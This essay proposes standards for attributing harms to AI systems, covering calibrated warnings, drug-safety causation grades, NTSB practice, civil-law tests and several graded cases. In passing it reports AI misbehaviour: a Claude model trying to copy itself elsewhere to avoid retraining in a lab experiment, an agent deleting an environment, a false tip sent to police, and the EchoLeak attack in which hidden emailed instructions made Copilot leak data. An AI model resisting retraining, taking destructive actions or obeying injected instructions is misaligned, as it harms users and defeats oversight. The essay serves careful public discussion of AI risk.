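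Fading also affects when the shepherd should raise a single alarm. Suppose a wolf is certain to come at some later date, and a false alarm today would reduce the response to it by 5%, a loss of 5 units. The false alarm then does 6 units of harm instead of 1, so the shepherd should raise the alarm only if the chance of a wolf is at least about 6%. He should still warn of some dangers that will probably not materialise, but not of every danger with a chance above 1%.

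The shepherd and the villagers may also weigh the harms differently. A wolf might do him 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, but do his neighbours, who own fewer sheep, only 10 times as much harm as interrupting their work. He would gain from an alarm with a 5% chance of being right, and they would be sensible to ignore it. Similarly, most of the burden of a pause in AI development would fall on developers and anyone waiting for a better product, rather than on AI safety campaigners.

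How much a false alarm should reduce belief in the next one depends on whether the alarms are independent. If a hundred alarms each have a separate 1% chance of being right, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. But if they all rest on a single assumption that has a 1% chance of being true, there is a 99% chance that all hundred are false. Each failure is then evidence against the assumption, so the next alarm deserves less belief than the last. Someone who warns that each new model will escape human control, always for the same reason, should lower their estimate of that risk each time a model doesn't escape.

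Audiences can also lump together alarms from independent sources. If 20 organisations raise one false alarm each and the public thinks of them all as "AI doomers", a twenty-first organisation that has made no mistakes gets only 36% of the original response. Each organisation then has too little reason to be careful, because its errors mostly harm the others.

False alarms would damage credibility less if audiences could tell honest warnings from careless ones. People who state probabilities and keep a public record can issue many warnings that don't come true without losing credibility, as long as disasters happen about as often as they predicted. This accuracy is hard to demonstrate for rare disasters. Even if someone's 1% warnings are perfectly calibrated, there is a 37% chance that none of the first hundred comes true, which would leave them with the same record as someone who invents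 dangers. People can build a record faster by also forecasting smaller events, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test by next June.

### Why the argument does not cover past events

A warning about a future danger can be worth raising at a 5% chance because people still have time to act. That reasoning doesn't justify claiming that AI caused a past harm. If an advocate thinks there is a 5% chance that a hospital's scheduling tool contributed to a missed scan, she can say so and ask for an investigation, and the hospital can switch the tool off while it checks. If she instead announces that the tool caused the missed scan, she adds no protection and is probably wrong.

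People who learn that an advocate sometimes invents evidence of AI harm have reason to discount all of that advocate's warnings, including the honest ones. The advocate might argue that a false story about one hospital is justified if it makes people take AI more seriously, because AI could cause a disaster. But the story can only have that effect while people believe the advocate's evidence is real. The boy in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" was lying, so the fable is a poor guide to how people should treat someone who was sincerely mistaken.

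It is harder to judge whether a warning is misleading when every word of it is true. In December 2024, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research published experiments in which they led a Claude model to believe that it would be retrained to behave badly, and in some of them it tried to copy itself elsewhere. A popular campaigning account told its followers that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. One of the researchers objected that this suggested the escape attempt had happened outside the laboratory. Somebody else replied that the post almost quoted the researcher's own summary, and that every short summary leaves out context. I think the researcher had the better case, because the post left out the fact that people had set up the situation on purpose. It could have included this in one more sentence, and the result would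 still have been worth a warning.

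## Attribution standards for AI safety advocacy

To describe a past harm accurately, an advocate has to decide how strong a claim the evidence supports. Doctors, climate scientists, accident investigators and judges routinely make similar decisions, and each profession has written rules for making them. Rules for AI are newer and mostly concern what companies must tell regulators.

### Suspected drug reactions

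A doctor who suspects that a drug harmed a patient faces much the same problem as a family that suspects a chatbot of causing harm. Each has one case and no control group, and the patient's illness is often an equally good explanation. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization, publishes a system for grading suspicions about drugs.

| Grade | Timing | Other explanations | After the patient stopped the drug |
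|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot account for the event | The patient's response fits what the drug does |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | The response is clinically reasonable |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also account for the event | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Improbable | Plausible | Not a criterion |

"Certain" also requires a specific, recognised kind of event, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after penicillin. If doubt remains, the reaction must have returned when the patient took the drug again (a *rechallenge*). A case is "conditional" while assessors wait for more data, and "unassessable" if the information is inadequate or contradictory and nobody can supplement it.

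Assessors usually start from "possible" or "probable" and move up or down a grade if that fits better. According to UMC, the system reduces disagreement between assessors but cannot prove that a drug caused an event or measure how much the drug contributed.

By these criteria, the link between a chatbot and a suicide could never be rated "certain", because suicide is not specific to chatbot use. A "probable" rating would need evidence about what happened when the person stopped using the chatbot. It would help to know that a teenager's mood had improved during the weeks when his parents took his phone away, although he would also have lost access to everything else on the phone.

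A rechallenge is easier with software than with drugs. Doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again, but engineers can repeat a request to an AI agent in an isolated copy of the original environment. Amazon could do this 100 times with the request that preceded its Kiro outage. If the agent deleted the environment in 40 trials, the deletion was not a rare result. However, the trials would not show what the engineer would have done without Kiro.

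One case is rarely enough to justify a general warning. UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one report, and that UMC judges a series of reports by criteria the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965, including whether the association is strong and whether larger doses have larger effects. If a chatbot's heaviest users had the highest suicide rate, that would fit the dose criterion, but distressed people may simply use chatbots more.

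### Confidence and likelihood

UMC's grades combine how probable a causal link is with how well it is documented. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, separates the two. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale of *confidence*, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, and a separate scale of *likelihood* for probability. According to changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, "likely" means a probability above 66%, though the boundaries are fuzzy.

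Suppose two hospitals each report a 70% chance that a scheduling tool contributed to a missed scan, one after analysing 10,000 appointments and the other after interviewing a single clerk. The first hospital can be much more confident in its estimate, and an advocate who repeats only the 70% conceals this difference.

Even the IPCC's authors have trouble with this system. *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the framework has not changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales are unclear. A charity's press officer is unlikely to do better, but she can give readers the same information by describing the evidence, such as by writing that the only source is one former employee.

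### Facts before causes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. NTSB's *Media Resources* explains that investigators publish a preliminary report of facts, without analysis or a cause, after about a month, and that journalists should not use those facts to speculate about the cause. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months for completing an investigation. The board can issue urgent safety recommendations at any point before then.

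Under these rules, US officials could have announced in March that the target coordinates for the school in Minab came from outdated data, but not that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, because investigators were still examining the software.

The NTSB's final reports are a less reliable model because they name a "probable cause" and list everything else as a contributing factor. In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it to rely on the human operator for emergency braking, and the operator was looking down towards her phone.

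The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and the state's weak oversight as contributing factors. It did not name the system's failure to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle as a probable cause or a contributing factor. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour when it detected her about 110 metres away, roughly twice the distance a car needs to stop from that speed. If the system had recognised her and been able to brake, she would probably have lived, so its failure was as much a but-for cause as the operator's.

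Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, calls the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions "highly surprising", because the board accepted that people are bad at monitoring highly automated vehicles. Advocates would do well to separate facts from causes, as the board does, but not to look for a single probable cause.

### The tests in civil law

A civil court asks whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's conduct. In California, where Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, juries usually consider a related question, whether the conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

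In most cases, the instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway, so the but-for test still applies. The wording matters more when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm alone, as when the hospital's tool and a clerk each deleted the same booking.

California's courts have also relaxed the test for causation in asbestos cases. A cancer patient does not have to prove whose fibres started the tumour, only that a company's product substantially added to the risk. Courts adopted this rule after researchers had established that asbestos causes cancer. Campaigners might want the same rule for chatbots, but no comparable research exists on chatbots and suicide.

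### Rules and evidence for AI

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents. Under the Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), they must report once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this as a but-for test. An incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. In the hospital example, the patient already had cancer, so the concrete harm is the three-month delay and any progression of the tumour in that time.

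The draft also counts indirect causes. If an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis as a result, the system's error caused the harm even though a person made the decision. (Makers of AI medical devices would report most such harms under separate rules.) Yet the draft excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors" by users. The exclusion may be a sensible limit on what companies must report, but it is a bad test of causation, because a user's mistake and a system's action can both be but-for causes. A company that took the exclusion to mean its product did not cause the harm would be under-attributing harm to that product.

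To protect evidence, the Act also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft guidance gives modifying log files and disabling monitoring tools as examples of such changes. These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those in products that other safety laws already cover. The Commission has apparently not published final guidance.

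Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have ten days to report a death even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused it. If they lack some information at first, they must record that it is missing.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious web page the agent reads, and "cognitive errors" such as misinterpreting a request. The last term describes observable behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. They say an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and information about the tools it used to distinguish these causes. Reproducing the incident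 also requires the exact model version and settings.

A flaw called EchoLeak shows the need for these records. In 2025 security researchers found that an attacker could obtain confidential data by emailing hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft's assistant Copilot, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot would mistake the hidden text for its user's request, or recognise it as malicious and comply anyway. The two failures may need different fixes. Logs of the model's written reasoning would help distinguish them, although that reasoning does not always match the process that produced the model's actions.

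Such logs may not exist when someone needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements that the companies would store nothing. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 81 days, so if an ordinary customer's agent had sent it, the log might have been gone by the time anyone noticed.

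### A scale for claims about AI

The following scale combines ideas from three fields, and no organisation has adopted or tested it. The questions about timing and other explanations come from drug safety, the "more likely than not" threshold comes from civil law, and the practice of separating facts from causes comes from accident investigation. The examples all concern the hospital's scheduling tool.

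| Level | Evidence required | Permitted sentence | Forbidden sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported involvement | An identified source places an AI system in the events | "A nurse says the hospital uses AI to move appointments." | "AI linked to delayed cancer diagnosis." |
| Confirmed involvement | Logs, documents or the operator's own account show which system was in use and what it did | "The scheduling tool moved her scan to the 13th." | "The tool's error delayed her diagnosis." |
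| Possible contribution | Confirmed involvement, suitable timing and a specific way the system could have led to the harm, but another explanation is about as good | "The tool may have contributed by moving the scan at short notice, but the letter also went to an old address." | "The tool contributed to the delay." |
| Probable contribution | Records or a comparison make contribution more likely than not, and someone has checked the main alternatives | "The tool probably contributed, since patients miss three times as many scans when it moves them." | "The tool caused the delay." |
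| Established cause | A specified counterfactual, and strong evidence that the harm would not have happened in it | "Without the tool, the clerk would have left the scan on the 20th, and the patient came that day." | "The tool alone caused the delay." |

There are two other possible verdicts, which protect against wrongly clearing AI.

| Verdict | Evidence required | Permitted sentence | Forbidden sentence |
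|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution unlikely | As strong as for "probable contribution", but pointing the other way | "The tool probably made no difference, since clerks choose equally early dates and patients miss as many scans." | "AI was not to blame, because a clerk approved the change." |
| Cannot be assessed | A statement of which evidence is missing and who has it | "Nobody outside the hospital can tell whether the tool contributed, because the hospital has not released its logs." | "There is no evidence that AI played a part." |

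The last forbidden sentence may be literally true, but many readers would take it to mean that someone had looked for evidence and found none.

Claims about a rate need a separate grade from claims about a person. Suppose a large trial shows that patients miss 50% more scans when the tool reschedules them. This is strong evidence that the tool contributes to missed scans in general. But a risk ratio of 1.5 gives a probability of necessary causation (the chance that a patient who missed a rescheduled scan would otherwise have attended) of only about 0.33 (1 − 1/1.5). For any one patient, the trial alone therefore supports no more than "possible". If the tool also prevents some missed scans, 0.33 is a minimum.

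The boundaries between levels depend on judgement, as UMC acknowledges of its own grades. Researchers could measure how much by having two people grade the same 50 case files and counting how often they agree. One taxonomy in the AI Incident Database already uses similar labels, marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential", according to Sidhu and colleagues.

### Grading three cases

The public evidence about the Minab strike changed several times in 2026, so the case shows how a grade should move.

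| Date | Maven | Claude | Permitted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Cannot be assessed | Cannot be assessed | "The US military reportedly uses Maven and Claude in Iran. It has not explained how it selected the school." |
| 18 March | Cannot be assessed | Cannot be assessed | "Early findings point to outdated intelligence. Investigators have not said whether software passed it on." |
| After Bloomberg's report in September | Probable contribution, if its sources are right | Cannot be assessed | "People involved in an unreleased review say that Maven recommended the school as a target." |

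These grades concern the strike itself, since journalists had already reported that the military was using both systems in the wider campaign. Headline writers switched from blaming an AI error to blaming people between the first two dates, but the grades did not change because nobody had published evidence about what Maven did with the outdated record. The grade rose in September because recommending a site for the first day makes an attack on it that day more likely. The condition "if its sources are right" has to stay until the Pentagon publishes the review.

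In the case of Adam Raine's death, ChatGPT's involvement is confirmed because both sides agree that he used it. Its contribution is only possible. The complaint quotes an exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged a step that might have alerted his family, which could have contributed to his death, but OpenAI points to risk factors from years earlier, and the full transcripts are under seal. An advocate could write that his parents accuse ChatGPT of talking him out of something that might have saved him, and that OpenAI denies causing his death. This grade would not support a claim that ChatGPT killed him, or a claim by OpenAI's defenders that his earlier difficulties rule out a contribution. If the transcripts confirm the exchange and show that he was wavering, the grade should rise to probable.

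In 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that it had reduced its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were doing part of the work. Salesforce sells such agents, so he had a reason to exaggerate their effect. The company also said that it had moved hundreds of support staff to other jobs, so not all of the 4,000 lost posts were dismissals. AI is therefore a possible contributor to the reduction. "Salesforce says AI let it cut 4,000 support posts" is accurate, while "AI destroyed 4,000 jobs" and "Salesforce used AI as an excuse" both claim more than the evidence supports. Figures on how many enquiries each remaining employee handles, with and without the agents, could largely settle how much AI contributed.

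### Four further rules

Anyone who cites a number of harms should also give the base rate, meaning how many would be expected without AI, or say that it is unknown. A campaigner who reports that 20 people died by suicide after using ChatGPT should mention that far more of its users would be expected to die by suicide even if it had no effect.

Claims of harm should name the specific system. "AI bombed a school" covers both Maven, for which there is now some evidence, and Claude, for which there is very little. Claims should also name the version, because OpenAI's results on tests involving users in distress changed so much during 2025 that a claim about "ChatGPT" could be right in June and wrong in November. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact version so that investigators can group incidents that involve the same system.

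*Advocates should say what would change the claim.* For Maven, they could write, "If the review shows that officers had already chosen the school for the first day, Maven's recommendation probably made no difference." It is best to write this when first publishing the claim, before anyone knows what the evidence will show. An author who cannot think of anything that would lower the grade has probably not considered the alternatives.

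*A correction should be as prominent as the original claim.* An organisation that emailed an accusation to 40,000 supporters should email the correction to the same people, rather than adding a note to a web page. Issuing the correction may reduce trust in the organisation, as it did for the news outlets in Freitag and Nyhan's experiment. The same standard applies to anyone who announced that AI was not involved and later learns that it was.

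### Companies hold the evidence

Under this scale, a company has a reason to withhold its logs, because critics without them can seldom establish more than a "possible contribution". The verdict "cannot be assessed" reduces this advantage because readers learn from it who has the evidence, but critics still lack the logs.

A company's refusal to release its logs can be evidence that its product contributed to a harm. Suppose there is an even chance that the product contributed, and the company releases its logs in nine out of ten cases where they clear the product but in one out of ten where they don't. A refusal then raises the probability that the product contributed to 90%. If the company refuses every request, the probability stays at 50%, which is why the Pentagon's general silence about the Minab strike revealed little about Maven.

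Other fields deal with the problem by compelling disclosure. Fox Rothschild's *No FOIA Disclosure* (2021) explains that companies taking part in an NTSB investigation must sign an agreement to disclose all relevant information. They provide technical expertise, but according to the NTSB (2024), the board alone analyses the facts and determines the cause. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a revised European product liability directive lets courts presume a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. Advocates could campaign for similar powers over AI incidents without exaggerating any incident.

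The objection is partly right, because investigations with full access take a year or more, and a company benefits from the doubt in the meantime. New reporting duties may also have gaps. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to European regulators, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

### Careful wording and attention

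"AI kills teenager" will probably attract more readers than any sentence the scale permits. The witness experiments suggest that exaggeration can also help advocates if few people hear the correction.

Careful sentences do not have to be vague. An advocate can give a numerical range, which reduces trust only slightly, or replace a strong verb with a specific allegation. The statement that ChatGPT allegedly urged a boy not to leave a sign for his family is more disturbing than "AI linked to suicide", and readers can see from it what to look for in the transcript. It is not known whether it spreads as widely.

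Attention also has limited value, since the climate message that most increased sharing did not increase tree planting. An organisation that needs donations this month may still gain by exaggerating. One that expects to give evidence to the same legislators in five years has more to lose, because those legislators and their staff are more likely than most readers to hear about its mistakes.

### Opponents who ignore the rules

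Companies and politicians will keep making claims that don't meet this scale's standards, such as Amazon's denial that AI caused its outage. If only advocates grade their claims, the public may hear them say that AI "possibly" caused a harm while their opponents say it "definitely" did not.

Advocates can use the scale to criticise those denials. To support its claim, Amazon would need evidence that the outage would have happened without Kiro, but it has not published any. A critic who applies the same standard to her own side is harder to dismiss as partisan. She may also benefit when others are caught exaggerating, as the cautious witness did after both witnesses proved wrong.

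Attributing harms carefully doesn't make an advocate more credible if the public thinks of everyone who warns about AI as one group. Several organisations adopting the same attribution scale and publicly correcting each other would therefore do more than one acting alone. They would still be at a disadvantage whenever nobody checks their opponents' claims.

### Acting on a possible contribution

Society should not wait for proof before acting on a serious danger, as some advocates will point out. The scale allows for this because it restricts only what people assert. Accident investigators issue urgent recommendations before they know the cause of a crash, and European law will require companies to report incidents when a causal link is reasonably likely.

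Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its tool raises the share of missed scans from 1% to 3%. If the tool moves 1,000 scans a month, the expected harm is two extra missed scans a month (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1). Having clerks do the work while the hospital investigates for a month would cost an extra £4,000. Switching the tool off is worthwhile if preventing a missed scan is worth more than £2,000, even though the tool is probably harmless. The hospital can explain its decision by saying that the tool may have contributed to missed scans and that staff are investigating.

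The possibility that an AI system contributed to a harm can justify an investigation, a duty to preserve and disclose logs, or a temporary suspension, because these measures are minor or reversible compared with the harm they might prevent. Making a company pay damages for a particular death requires showing at least that the death probably would not have happened without its product. A large enough expected harm could justify permanently banning a product without proof about any individual case, but the ban's supporters would have to show that the harm outweighed the product's benefits.

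American health officials could recommend suspending the rotavirus vaccine in 1999 without claiming that it had caused the reported bowel obstructions. If the later studies had cleared the vaccine, the officials would have had to defend the suspension, but they would not have had to retract a false claim.
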